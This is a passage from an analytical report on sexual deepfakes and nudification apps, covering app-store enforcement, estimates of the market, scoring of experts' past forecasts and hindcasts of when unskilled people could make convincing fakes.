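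The data also stop eight months before the Act's duties on platforms took effect, so they can show how people responded to the prospect of enforcement but not whether removal within 48 hours works. The researchers found no sign that any of the three sites was removing images in response to the new law. Forum A seemed to offer no way to request a removal, and posts on the imageboard usually disappeared within days anyway.

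### Apps that changed after review

App stores are easier to police than forums because Apple and Google approve every app they list. In January 2026, *Broken Promises*, by the technology watchdog Tech Transparency Project, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could fully or partly undress women in photographs. Apple removed at least 28 apps that month and threatened to remove Grok too, according to AppleInsider's *Deepfake nonconsensual porn apps are advertising in the App Store*.

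New apps kept appearing. In July, San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple remove eight apps from its store and that Google remove five, as TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026) reported, and Apple took several down. In October, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) reported that in a new test, four accounts registered to a fictional 13-year-old could together download 135 apps that the group classed as nudification apps. Three days after the group asked for comment, Apple tightened its rules on NCII and hidden features. Google suspended apps that broke its rules and restricted related searches.

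The October test also showed that apps Apple and Google had removed from their stores still worked on phones that already had them. Removal makes the apps harder for new users to find, but it doesn't stop people who have already installed them from using them.

A larger operation came to light in November. Patel (2026), in *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds*, summarises a Wired investigation into a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains. The apps posed as harmless services, such as pet portraits or language lessons, but could show some users a hidden deepfake generator. A researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics attributed the whole network to a single operator. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports that investigators traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in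 Hong Kong.

Apple said the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers had replaced the content later. It removed 19 of them. Google had already removed most of those in its store, and Meta acted against 11,600 advertising accounts linked to the network. Similar apps and advertisements were still appearing as Wired finished its work.

The network shows how easily a seller can replace a banned app. If one developer can prepare a newly disguised app in a day and a reviewer takes a month to catch it, the developer can keep about 30 apps available at once.

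Even if app stores removed every disguised app, ordinary face-swapping apps would remain. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* describes a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand. They found that 109 could produce synthetic NCII, and another 16 refused only some of the attempts. Most of these apps advertise harmless fun, so a store can't ban the category without removing a product that many people use for other things.

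The same overlap inflates the best-known estimate of the market. The Tech Transparency Project reported that its 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. In April, its *Dangerous by Design* had reported 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue for a different set of apps. Because the sets differ, the 32-fold difference in revenue doesn't measure six months of growth. The October searches included generic phrases for editing photographs and making videos, and the group counted any app among the top results that passed its test. The total therefore includes general-purpose apps, including Grok, which Sherman names. It also includes apps that could only put someone in a bikini or lingerie, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026).

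The $3.9 billion includes all of each app's income, even payments from people who never made a sexual image. It is what the apps earned worldwide, and Apple and Google keep only a share, although Sherman describes the whole sum as their revenue. U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) cites a narrower figure of more than $100 million for apps that sellers had advertised on Meta's platforms as makers of NCII. This smaller figure is a much closer measure of demand for sexual deepfakes.

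### Why enforcement may still reduce casual use

Counts of forum posts mostly measure the activity of committed users. Someone who tries a nudification app once, out of curiosity or spite, may never join a forum, and if a blocked search makes that person give up, the counts won't show it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could observe only sites that stayed open and people who kept posting. They also cite earlier studies of other kinds of banned communities. Some found less activity on the platform that imposed the ban, and some found that users moved elsewhere.

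A made-up example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose 100 casual users make one image each and ten committed users make 50 each. They then face three new obstacles, such as a blocked search, a removed app and a refused payment. If each obstacle stops 30% of the remaining casual users and 5% of the remaining committed ones, about 34 casual users and between eight and nine committed users are left. The number of makers falls by 61% but the number of images by only 23%, and the skill threshold stays the same.

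The disguised apps provide some evidence of this. In September 2026, investigators found 27 of them in Google's store, with just over 350,000 downloads in total, or about 13,000 each. Nudification websites that operate openly attract tens of millions of visitors a month. An app that has to pass as a pet-portrait maker is hard for a stranger to find without an advertisement, and Meta can block the advertisements. However, the October test found dozens of usable apps with a few ordinary searches, so the extra effort in the app stores was still small.

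Another clue is that public requests to Grok fell between the New Year and March 2026. The restrictions probably contributed, because users have little reason to ask publicly for something Grok refuses. But the novelty had also worn off by then, press coverage had made users more aware of the risk, and some may have moved to private tools.

Casual users matter because many victims know the person who made the image. In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, which Wyden's office cites, 15% of US public high school students knew of AI-generated NCII depicting someone at their school. Obstacles that would barely slow a regular on a deepfake forum could stop some of the people behind such cases. Surveys taken before and after a new law or a wave of removals, asking people whether they had ever made such an image, would measure this effect far better than counting posts.

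## Scoring the predictions made at the time

Within about three months of the first Reddit posts, journalists and researchers had begun predicting where deepfakes would lead. Most of those predictions were for dates that have now passed, and we can score some of them against later events.

### From a quotation to a score

A scorer identifies each prediction's claim, deadline and resolution criterion, then compares the claim with what happened and marks the prediction right, wrong or too vague. A prediction is too vague if two people who agree on all the facts could reasonably mark it differently.

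Statements about the present are easy to mistake for forecasts. In 2018 an expert told Poynter that people without deep learning experience could not make a convincing fake, and Poynter's own failed attempt that year supports this. The expert was describing 2018 and made no claim about 2025, so the ease of making fakes today does not count against the statement.

A bet among AI researchers in June 2018 had all three elements. According to Climateer Invest's *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018), a repost of an article from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, the "yes" side would win if, by the end of 2018, someone made a deepfake video about a political candidate that got more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it. The stakes were cocktails. The election could be anywhere in the world, and Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet on "yes", according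 to a Wired article quoted in Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018).

The details of the criterion mattered, because both sides could have claimed to be right under a looser bet about "a viral political deepfake". Fortune reported that a fake video of Barack Obama, released that April by the director Jordan Peele, had more than 4.8 million views by September. But Obama was not a candidate, and Peele had made the video to warn people about deepfakes, so nobody needed to debunk it.

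After the American midterm elections in November, InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* discussed a misleading clip of a journalist, but its maker had only sped up real footage. No qualifying video seems to have appeared in any other country either, so the "no" side won.

The scorer also measures the lead time between a correct prediction and the event, or how far off the deadline was if a prediction with a deadline was wrong. Vague predictions can score well on lead time, because someone who says that a thing will happen "sooner or later" gets a longer lead time the longer it takes. A long lead time is therefore impressive only if the forecaster also gave a date.

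### The Brier score

Marking predictions right or wrong ignores how confident the forecaster was. The Brier score takes confidence into account. If *fᵢ* is the probability given to event *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the score over *N* forecasts is

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*fᵢ* − *oᵢ*)².

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

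Few public forecasts about deepfakes included a probability, but a later one did. *Will there be a major deepfake scandal*, a question on a play-money prediction market, was about the 2024 US presidential campaign. To count, a deepfake had to be made to influence the election, reach at least 100,000 voters and still be believed by many people after it was debunked. At one point the market gave this a 26% chance. That forecast scores (0.26 − 1)² = 0.548 if the scandal happened and (0.26 − 0)² = 0.068 if it did not. Even if 26% was the right probability, the expected score was 0.26 × 0.548 + 0.74 × 0.068, or about 0.19. One score is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, which has to be judged by an average over many questions.

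Crootof's bet gives only a range for her probability. If both sides valued the drinks equally, she should have bet on "yes" only if she thought the event more likely than not. It did not happen, so her Brier score would be between 0.25 and 1.

Most of the other predictions cannot be scored because they contain no number. The US intelligence community's 2019 threat assessment, quoted in Strategic Study India's *Trust Your Eyes* (2019), warned that adversaries "probably will" try to use deepfakes. If they did try, a reader who takes "probably" to mean 55% would score the forecast at 0.20, and one who takes it to mean 90% would score it at 0.01. The warning also has no deadline, and a failed attempt might never become public.

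A prediction can be hard to score even if it includes a number and a date. One widely repeated claim was that 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2026. The formula does not apply because the 90% is a share of content, not the chance of an event. A scorer also can't mark the claim right or wrong without first deciding whether "content" means web pages, hours of video or what people look at.

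### Predictions about skill

On 11 December 2017, Cole (2017) wrote in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We're All F**ked* that the world was "on the verge" of making it "trivially easy" to fabricate believable videos of people. Mollick's eight-minute video, which came five years and two months later, is a fair match for that description. Cole was right about the direction, but "on the verge" doesn't specify a date. By February 2018 Cole was more cautious, telling the American radio network PRI, "I'm not going to say it's easy," and explaining that making a deepfake took patience and some knowledge of AI.

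In January 2018, FakeApp's developer described a plan to let users choose a video, download a network for a particular face from a public library and swap the faces by pressing one button (The Next Web, 2018). Public libraries of faces did appear, and the celebrity files that Hawkins and colleagues counted had been in circulation since late 2022, almost five years after the plan. But using them took far more than pressing one button, and one-photograph tools had already made such a library unnecessary for many purposes. The plan was also not an independent forecast, because the developer could help make it come true.

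Chesney and Citron predicted in *Deep Fakes*, which circulated as a draft from July 2018, that user-friendly tools would spread beyond experts through ordinary commerce and black markets. They compared this with the spread of Photoshop and of malware services. DeepNude went on sale between eight and eleven months after the draft appeared, and paid websites followed.

*Deepfakes* (Hwang, 2020), a May 2020 forecast for NATO's centre for strategic communications, gave the clearest account of packaging, in which a few skilled people turn a technique into an app that anyone can use. Hwang expected this to make simple deepfakes steadily more accessible. He was right, though DeepNude had already shown it. He was less accurate about pictures. He argued that their quality would decline when a maker had little material showing the target, which would limit whom deepfakes could convincingly depict.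 That limit held for some techniques, but tools that needed only one photograph soon weakened it.

### Predictions about realism

Most forecasts of when fakes would become convincing were too early. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, told Cole in December 2017 that people would be unable to recognize forgeries "in a few months". Three months later, the New York Times reporter's unaided attempt was only semi-realistic.

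Jezebel's *Creeps Are Making AI-Generated Porn Using Celeb Faces* repeats a January 2018 remark by Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, that people could still spot a fake if they looked closely. He expected this to change within "a year or two", according to Diplomatic Courier's *Not Fake News*. The same article cites Cole's view that his prediction "didn't even hold for two months", because similar videos had appeared all over Reddit. That was evidence of how many people were making deepfakes, but Eckersley's prediction was about whether viewers could spot one by looking closely. Lee's video was still unconvincing almost two years after Eckersley spoke.

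Andrew Grotto, a security researcher at Stanford, gave a similar estimate in July 2018. In CBS News' *I never said that! High-tech deception of 'deepfake' videos*, he said that within a year or two people would find it "really hard" to tell a fake video from a real one.

Hao Li, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC), came closest to a scorable forecast, because he specified the users, the quality and the date. On 18 September 2019 he told a conference at MIT that in two to three years, easy-to-use tools would make deepfakes that the naked eye could hardly detect. Two days later he told CNBC that ordinary people would be able to make "perfectly real" deepfakes in six to 12 months. Futurism's *Deepfake Pioneer* reports both forecasts, and USC ICT's *Half A Year to a Year Away From 'Perfectly Real' Deepfakes* (2019) confirms the date of the second.

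Li said he had changed his mind because of growing work on deepfakes and the popularity of a Chinese face-swapping app. But WBUR's *Perfect Deepfake Tech Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected* (2019) gives the app's release date as 30 August, which was almost three weeks before his first forecast. The app also put users' faces only into its own stock clips, so its popularity was weak evidence that people would soon be able to fake whatever they liked.

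In the WBUR interview, Li used a stricter standard, under which even the best possible algorithm could not tell a perfect deepfake from a real video. Ordinary makers had not reached that standard by early 2026, when a commercial detector flagged more than 13,000 of the sexual images that Cui and colleagues collected. By the naked-eye standard, an unskilled person could probably first meet the high bar in 2025. The Conversation's *Deepfakes Leveled up in 2025* (2025) gives the same year for video calls and clips on social media. Li's first forecast was therefore about three years too early, and his revised one about five. Mollick's video could already have fooled strangers in 2023, so a more lenient scorer would reduce both errors by about two years.

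The Conversation also reports that deepfake quality in 2025 far exceeded what many experts had expected a few years earlier. But Champandard, Grotto and Li had all expected convincing fakes by 2020. The experts who were surprised in 2025 may have become more cautious after those predicted dates passed, or they may never have been as bold as the people journalists quoted. Either way, this case does not show that experts always underestimate AI.

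Forecasters probably predicted dates that were too early because they were looking at the best examples, which skilled people had made and selected. Tools that gave most beginners equally good results came several years later.

### Predictions about elections

Hany Farid, an expert in digital forensics, told CBS News in July 2018 that he expected deepfakes to start appearing in that year's midterms and in the 2020 presidential election. He was probably wrong about the midterms, and whether he was right about 2020 depends on what "start" means. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) excerpted on its website an article from the 2020 campaign, which reported that deepfakes had made "little more than a cameo", though many people had expected them to play a lead role.

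Other warnings about 2020 are even harder to score. In GigaLaw's *Deepfake Videos Pose Threat to 2020 Election, Security Researchers Warn*, the experts made the danger conditional on the media failing to adopt strict policies, although the headline omits that condition. A forecaster who gives this kind of warning can claim to be right whether or not the harm occurs. A creator's text reproduced on the design website Motionographer quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution as saying that deepfakes would feature in the election "in some way", which a single obscure clip would satisfy.

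Some experts made better predictions. In July 2019, AP's *Deepfake videos pose a threat, but 'dumbfakes' may be worse* reported that experts were sure voters would see many more crudely edited videos before the election. CNET's *Deepfakes' biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn't what you'd think* reported that experts agreed a deepfake of a candidate was unlikely to disrupt the vote.

The table gives the marks for the main predictions. The errors for realism assume that ordinary people could make convincing fakes by 2025.

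| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Mark | Lead time or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2017 | Cole | Believable fake videos will be trivially easy to make | None | Right, but too vague on timing | 5 years 2 months' lead |
| Dec 2017 | Champandard | People won't be able to distinguish forgeries | "A few months" | Wrong | About 7 years too early |
| Jan 2018 | FakeApp's developer | One-button face swaps from a public library | None | Partly right | Almost 5 years' lead for the library |
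| Jan 2018 | Eckersley | Fakes will survive a close look | Jan 2020 | Wrong for ordinary makers | About 5 years too early |
| June 2018 | Crootof | A deepfake of a candidate will get 2 million views before debunking | End of 2018 | Wrong | Not applicable |
| July 2018 | *Deep Fakes* | User-friendly tools will spread beyond experts | None ("rapidly") | Right | 8 to 11 months' lead |
| July 2018 | *Deep Fakes* | Fakes are "bound to" tip an election | None ("sooner or later") | Too vague | Not applicable |
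| July 2018 | Farid | Deepfakes will start to appear in US elections | Nov 2018 and Nov 2020 | Probably wrong for 2018, too vague for 2020 | Not applicable |
| July 2018 | Grotto | Fake videos will be really hard to spot | July 2020 | Wrong for ordinary makers | About 5 years too early |
| 18 Sept 2019 | Li | Easy tools will make fakes that fool the eye | Sept 2022 | Wrong | About 3 years too early |
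| 20 Sept 2019 | Li | Ordinary people will make "perfectly real" fakes | Sept 2020 | Wrong | About 5 years too early |
| May 2020 | Hwang | Simple deepfakes will become more accessible | None | Right | Already under way |

The table can't show what share of all expert predictions were correct, because these predictions are not a random sample. Journalists tend to quote striking opinions, and people remember a forecast better if it turned out very right or very wrong. The table does suggest that predicting when the results would be convincing was harder than predicting easier access.

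### Whether observers expected the wrong harm

Critics often say that observers foresaw easy access to deepfakes but expected political deception to be the main harm, when women targeted with sexual deepfakes suffered first and most. Good evidence supports this criticism of security researchers and officials.

The best example is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 researchers on how people might misuse AI over the following five years. It correctly predicted that AI would lower the cost of attacks and allow more people to carry them out. But its example of AI giving a low-skilled person a high-skilled capability was a self-aiming sniper rifle. It put fake video under "political security", with a scenario in which state leaders seem to make inflammatory remarks. Sexual deepfakes had appeared while the researchers were writing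 it, and the discussion of political security covers them in one paragraph, as an early sign that people might stop trusting video and an illustration of online platforms' power over what spreads.

Engadget's *Fake porn is the new fake news, and the internet isn't ready* (January 2018) also presented the Reddit videos as the next threat to the news. The British innovation foundation Nesta included *Deepfake videos get weaponised* in its predictions for 2019 and asked how people would hold their leaders to account. Someone had already used a sexual deepfake as a weapon against Rana Ayyub in April 2018.

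However, other writers warned from the start that private people could be targets. Cole's first article said it was easy to imagine an amateur programmer making a sex tape of someone they wanted to harass. DeepNude's developer was close to being such an amateur, having begun to learn the basics of AI only about two years before its release, according to an interview quoted in Sophos' *$50 DeepNude app undresses women with a single click* (2019). In February 2018, the headline of Wright's *Welcome to the age of 'deepfake' porn* told readers that their role in a sex film was "just a few selfies away". That came true for still images within 13 to 17 months.

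The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019) warned that everybody was a potential target. When DeepNude appeared, the campaigner Katelyn Bowden said in Dazed's *This horrific deepfake app generates realistic nudes in seconds* that anyone could now become a victim. Chesney and Citron predicted that most victims of fake sex videos would be female and discussed harm to individuals before harm to society.

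Many of these warnings described something that had already begun. Vice's *The Toxic Online Culture of AI-Assisted Porn* reports that users of the original Reddit forum were sharing deepfakes of former girlfriends and other private citizens before the forum closed in February 2018. Chesney and Citron quote one man who had used about 380 photographs from a former schoolmate's social media accounts to make one. After that winter, the question left to forecast was how many private people would become targets once deepfakes were easier to make.

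The criticism is therefore too broad. Reporters who followed the forums and lawyers who had worked on online abuse identified the right victims early. Many security specialists knew about the same abuse but treated it as an early sign of something more important. Part of the difference comes from what each group set out to study, since readers would not expect a NATO paper on disinformation to focus on sexual abuse.

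The assumption that a deepfake needs many images of its target may also have misled people. In September 2018, a Fortune explainer said that politicians and business leaders were especially at risk because so many recordings of them were public, although it also mentioned revenge porn as a danger to ordinary women. Its emphasis on public figures made sense when a good fake could require hours of footage, but fame mattered much less once one photograph was enough.

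Deception did increase later. CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* describes a boom in incidents as the tools became easier to use. In 2020 the Carnegie Endowment judged the threat of financial harm low but noted that experts disagreed widely about how fast it would grow. People who worried about deception were right that deepfakes could deceive, but mostly wrong about the timing and about which harm would dominate the early years.

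### What the sceptics got right

By 2020 some experts argued that the danger had been exaggerated. Keir Giles, a specialist on Russia, called deepfakes the "dog that never barked", because people had heard so many warnings that a fake would no longer shock them. This was a fair description of elections up to that point. Li had also told WBUR in 2019 that nobody needed deepfakes to spread disinformation.

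Hwang expected simple deepfakes to become less of a threat as they spread, because a popular app produces many examples that researchers can use to train software to recognise its output. In a second paper, for CSET in July 2020, he concluded that crude fakes could be kept "largely at bay" and that the greater danger would come from skilled groups making fakes for a particular purpose.

This argument was reasonable for disinformation, but it fails for sexual deepfakes, because exposing one as fake does not undo the harm and sites that exist to share them have no reason to remove them. Chesney, Citron and Farid objected to both men in Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes*, noting that 96% of the roughly 15,000 deepfake videos Deeptrace had found were sexual. Hwang had said that platforms were leaving deepfakes "relegated to sites with too few users to have a major effect", but by early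 2026 nudification websites had about 40 million visitors a month.

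## Testing whether simple methods would have forecast it

Most of the experts who named a date for convincing fakes chose one that was years too early. A simple rule might have served them better than their judgement, and a hindcast can test this by making a forecast now for a past date, using only information available before that date. Farmer and Lafond (2015) used hindcasts in *How predictable is technological progress?* to test a rule for predicting the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and beer.

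Nobody seems to have published such a test for sexual deepfakes. The hindcasts below are original calculations from the dated record, for the end of June 2018, the end of December 2019 and 1 August 2022. They compare three methods:

- **Extrapolation** extends the trend in reported attempts.
- **The lag method** measures how long earlier techniques took to get from research to a mass service.
- **The remaining-steps method** asks which tasks still need an expert, and whether anyone can earn money by automating them.

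### When the low bar fell

For the high bar, the scores below use June 2025, the middle of the year in which an unskilled person could probably first meet it. The evidence from nudification websites showed only that the low bar had been met by the summer of 2024, but an older investigation gives a much earlier date. In *Automating Image Abuse*, Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020) studied a chat bot that opened on 11 July 2019, two weeks after DeepNude's makers withdrew their program. The bot needed one photograph, worked on a phone and was free, though users could pay about $1.50 to remove the watermark. By the end of July 2020, users had publicly shared 104,852 of its images. In a poll of its users, 70% said they mainly targeted private individuals and 16% said celebrities.

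The success rate is less certain. The bot probably ran a version of DeepNude, and Cole (2019), in *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*, reported that DeepNude's results varied dramatically across more than a dozen test photographs. But the low bar requires only that people recognise the target, and this kind of software doesn't alter the face. An unskilled person could therefore probably meet the low bar from the bot's first day in July 2019, and by October 2020 at the latest, when Ajder and colleagues published. The scores use the earlier date.

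### Extrapolating from the attempts

By June 2018 only one timed attempt had succeeded, the New York Times reporter's in March. One data point isn't enough to estimate a rate of decline, so a forecaster would have had to borrow a rate from another technology. The fastest fall in Farmer and Lafond's data is in the cost of DNA sequencing, which halved about every 9.9 months. A slower option is the rule of thumb that computing costs halve every two years.

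| Requirement | March 2018 | Limit | Halvings needed | Date at 9.9 months | Date at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $85.96 | $10 | 3.1 | 2020 | 2024 |
| Time | 3 days | 1 hour | 6.2 | 2023 | 2030 |
| Pictures of one face | 1,861 | 1 | 10.9 | 2027 | 2039 |

Both resolution criteria require all three limits to be met at once, so the forecast date is when the last one is met, between 2027 and 2039. This assumes that the number of pictures needed falls at the same rate as the price of computing. There is no reason why it should, but there is no better rate to extrapolate from. Without the limit on pictures, the forecast is 2023 to 2030, which is still far too late for the low bar. That range contains the right year for the high bar, but only by accident, because a curve of time and money does not measure realism.

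By December 2019 there had been two successful attempts. Lee had spent more time and money than the New York Times, so the trend was in the wrong direction. If both had kept rising at the same rates, a face swap in December 2025 would have taken almost seven years and cost more than $280,000. A forecaster who extrapolated this trend would have concluded that unskilled people would never meet either bar.

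The forecast is still wrong with borrowed rates. Starting from Lee's 2,598 pictures of one face, these rates give a date between 2029 and 2042, so a year and a half of new evidence would have made the forecast less accurate.

Four months later, Schulz (2020) described using a phone app to put his own face on a television host in *The Deepfake iPhone Apps Are Here*. It took one selfie and about ten minutes, and it cost nothing. Schulz thought the result was at least as convincing as the New York Times reporter's. The app only worked with clips it supplied, so it could not have made a sexual deepfake.

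A statistician would have refused to extrapolate from two attempts at all. In Farmer and Lafond's model, the logarithm of a cost drifts steadily while random shocks accumulate. If *m* is the number of past yearly changes, *K* is the size of a typical yearly shock and τ is the number of years ahead, the expected squared error of a forecast is

*K*² · (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) · (τ + τ²/*m*), for *m* > 3.

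Two attempts give only one change, so the formula has no answer. More data would have helped less than one might hope. Farmer and Lafond found that costs which fall faster also fluctuate more. On the line they fitted, a cost that halves every 6.5 months would have a *K* of about 1. With five past changes, a typical five-year forecast would then be wrong by a factor of about 80, or three and a half years of progress. (No technology in their data improved that fast, so this figure stretches their line.)

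The problem would also have remained with an experience curve, which ties cost to the total number of units produced instead of to the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two approaches mostly err in the same direction and by a similar amount.

In August 2022 the forecast would have depended on whether the forecaster counted Schulz's attempt. If it is included, the best-fitting line for time drops below an hour in February 2021, so the forecaster would have concluded that the time limit was no longer an obstacle. The line still rises if the attempt is left out, and the forecast would still have been that the time would never drop below an hour.

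A forecaster could also have used a better rate by then. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite, which means it halved about every 6.3 months. This rate gives November 2023 for all three requirements when applied to the New York Times attempt, and November 2025 when applied to Lee's. For the high bar, the first date is 19 months too early and the second is five months too late.

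The score is good, but the calculation behind it is flawed. It assumes that the number of pictures needed fell gradually from thousands to one, when DeepNude already needed only one in 2019. It also leaves out realism, the only part of the high bar that was still in doubt.

### Counting the months from research to mass service

The lag method needs dates for several techniques that have already spread. A mass service here means one that people can use from a phone or browser without running the model themselves.

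For face swapping, code came first. Researchers published a neural network for the task in November 2016, but Mirsky and Lee note that the open-source tools that spread were based on a different one, which the Reddit user published. Anderson, an engineer at Stanford University, dates the Reddit forum to 2 November 2017, and the Daily American reports that users of Reddit and the code-sharing site GitHub began sharing their own versions of the software that year. FakeApp followed in January 2018. According to its announcement, quoted in Reason, users could run the whole process without installing a programming language or reading code. The first mass service was the Chinese phone app released on 30 August 2019. It needed only one portrait, and MIT Technology Review reported that it became the most downloaded free entertainment app in China's Apple store within two days.

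The starting point for image-to-image networks is pix2pix. Cole dates it to 2017, when it was formally published, but its developers had put the paper and code online in November 2016. Ajder and colleagues date DeepNude's launch to 23 June 2019, and the chat bot opened 18 days later.

The paper that established the standard method for diffusion models appeared in June 2020, and the first widely used open-weight diffusion model came out in August 2022. Hawkins and colleagues date the main site for sharing fine-tuned versions to November 2022. Dozens of automated nudification services were running in 2023, but nobody has traced which models they used, so it is a guess that they relied on these open-weight models.

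| Technique | Paper to public code or weights | Code to packaged product | Product to mass service | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face swapping | Began as code | 1 to 2 months | About 20 months | About 22 months |
| Image-to-image networks | None | 31 months | Under 1 month | 32 months |
| Diffusion models | 26 months | 3 months | 2 to 13 months | 31 to 42 months |

Individual stages vary widely in length. Packaging took one or two months for face swapping and 31 months for image-to-image networks. The totals vary much less, from 22 to 42 months, so a forecaster would do better to predict the total directly than to add up predictions for each stage.

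By June 2018 only one of these lags was complete, the month or two between the face-swapping code and FakeApp. If the next stage had taken as long, a mass service would have arrived by March 2018. None had arrived by June, so the forecaster could only have predicted one "any month now", about a year too early for the low bar.

A forecaster in December 2019 could have seen that face-swapping took 20 months to go from a program to a mass service. Adding 20 months to DeepNude's launch date gives February 2021. The bot had already opened five months before the forecast, but Ajder and colleagues did not expose it until October 2020, so anyone relying on published reports would have been forecasting something that had already happened.

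For the high bar, the method had no starting date in 2018 or 2019, because a forecaster would have struggled to name a published technique that could produce a convincing picture of a given person from one photograph. In August 2022, a forecaster could plausibly have started from either of two dates. Adding 22 to 32 months to the date of the June 2020 diffusion paper gives April 2022 to February 2023. Adding the same interval to April 2022, when the developer of the first popular diffusion product announced it, gives February to December 2024. The two ranges are a year apart, and both are too early.

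### Asking which expert steps remain

FakeApp left its users to collect pictures, train the network and judge the result. In January 2018 its developer promised a one-button version within weeks, according to Sophos News (2018). It had not appeared by June, so a forecaster in June would have known that someone wanted to automate the remaining steps, but also that this did not guarantee it would happen on schedule.

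Image-to-image networks such as pix2pix offered a way to avoid all three steps. DeepNude's developer told Cole that he got the idea when he saw a similar network turn daytime photographs into night scenes. He sold the program because his earlier businesses had failed and he needed money. A forecaster in June 2018 could not have known about him, but could have seen that the parts were public and that the banned Reddit forum had drawn a large audience. The sensible prediction was that unskilled people would be able to make still pictures before videos, though the method gives no date for either.

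The method did better in December 2019. The only obstacles left for still pictures were the price and the installation, and DeepNude's makers had said publicly that they underestimated the demand. Ajder and colleagues later reported that the site had more than 500,000 visitors and 95,000 downloads before it closed, and that a buyer paid $30,000 for the licence. The developer had told Cole in June 2019 that if he did not do it, someone else would "in a year". That implies June 2020, 11 months after the bot appeared. The bot did not independently confirm his forecast, since it probably ran on a copy of his own software.

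The method also predicted the order correctly. In October 2020, Ajder and colleagues wrote that making face-swapped videos still required moderate programming skill and a graphics card, while using the bot required neither.

By August 2022, software had also removed much of the work of swapping faces. *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media*, published in February 2022, describes methods that can swap any two faces without retraining, and commercial apps for users with no technical knowledge. Meeting the high bar still required more realism, and several companies were competing to sell realistic image generation. If we again allow one year, the forecast is August 2023, almost two years too early.

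### How the methods compare

The table gives errors against July 2019 for the low bar and June 2025 for the high bar. By August 2022 the report on the chat bot had already shown that the low bar was met, so only the high bar was left to forecast.

| Hindcast | Method | Forecast | Error in months | Width of range in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018, low bar | Extrapolation | 2027 to 2039 | 92 to 245 late | 153 |
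| June 2018, low bar | Lags | Any month now | About 12 early | No range |
| June 2018, low bar | Remaining steps | Yes, but no date | Not scorable | No range |
| June 2018, high bar | Extrapolation | 2027 to 2039 | 21 to 174 late | 153 |
| June 2018, high bar | Lags, remaining steps | No date | Not scorable | No range |
| Dec 2019, low bar | Extrapolation | Never | Wrong direction | No range |
| Dec 2019, low bar | Lags | Jan 2020 to Feb 2021 | 6 to 19 late | 13 |
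| Dec 2019, low bar | Remaining steps | Jan to June 2020 | 6 to 11 late | 5 |
| Dec 2019, high bar | Extrapolation | Never | Wrong direction | No range |
| Dec 2019, high bar | Lags, remaining steps | No date | Not scorable | No range |
| Aug 2022, high bar | Extrapolation at a borrowed rate | Nov 2023 to Nov 2025 | 19 early to 5 late | 24 |
| Aug 2022, high bar | Lags | Aug 2022 to Feb 2023, or Feb to Dec 2024 | 28 to 34 early, or 6 to 16 early | 28, including a one-year gap |
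| Aug 2022, high bar | Remaining steps | Aug 2022 to Aug 2023 | 22 to 34 early | 12 |

For the low bar, forecasting from lags or remaining steps worked much better than extrapolation. Both methods treat the event as a product launch, which it was. Even a late forecast from either method would have given a legislator in December 2019 reason to act within months, while the trend line would have suggested no need to act.

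No method forecast the high bar well on sound grounds. The remaining-steps forecast of August 2022 has the narrowest range, but only because of the one-year allowance, and the true date lies well outside it. Counting steps can show that a beginner can run a product, but not how often strangers will mistake its output for a photograph. A forecaster would have needed repeated tests on viewers with the same kind of pictures, and no such series existed.

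### Hindsight and the small sample

The milestones in these chains were chosen with hindsight, and other choices give different lags. Starting the first chain from the November 2016 research paper instead of the Reddit user's code adds a year. The Chinese app worked only with stock clips. If a mass service must accept the user's own footage, the earliest firm evidence is *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021), which lists three paid face-swapping websites. The lag from FakeApp could then be as long as 38 months instead of 20. For diffusion models, even the order of the milestones is debatable, because people were using a closed commercial product before the open weights came out.

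A more serious bias is that all three techniques in the table did reach the public. Researchers publish many image-processing networks that nobody ever turns into a product, and those have no lag to record. The probability a forecaster needs is

Pr(service by date *t*) = Pr(someone ever packages it) × Pr(lag is short enough, given that someone does).

The table is evidence only about the second factor. If that factor is 90% but people package only a third of comparable techniques, the forecast should be 30%. Estimating the first factor would require a list of techniques made in, say, 2017, before anyone knew which would matter.

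Three cases also give an unreliable range. If the lags were independent draws from one distribution, the chance that the next one would fall outside the range of the first *n* would be 2/(*n* + 1), or one half for three cases. The range is even less reliable than this because the cases are not independent: they share researchers, customers and sometimes code.

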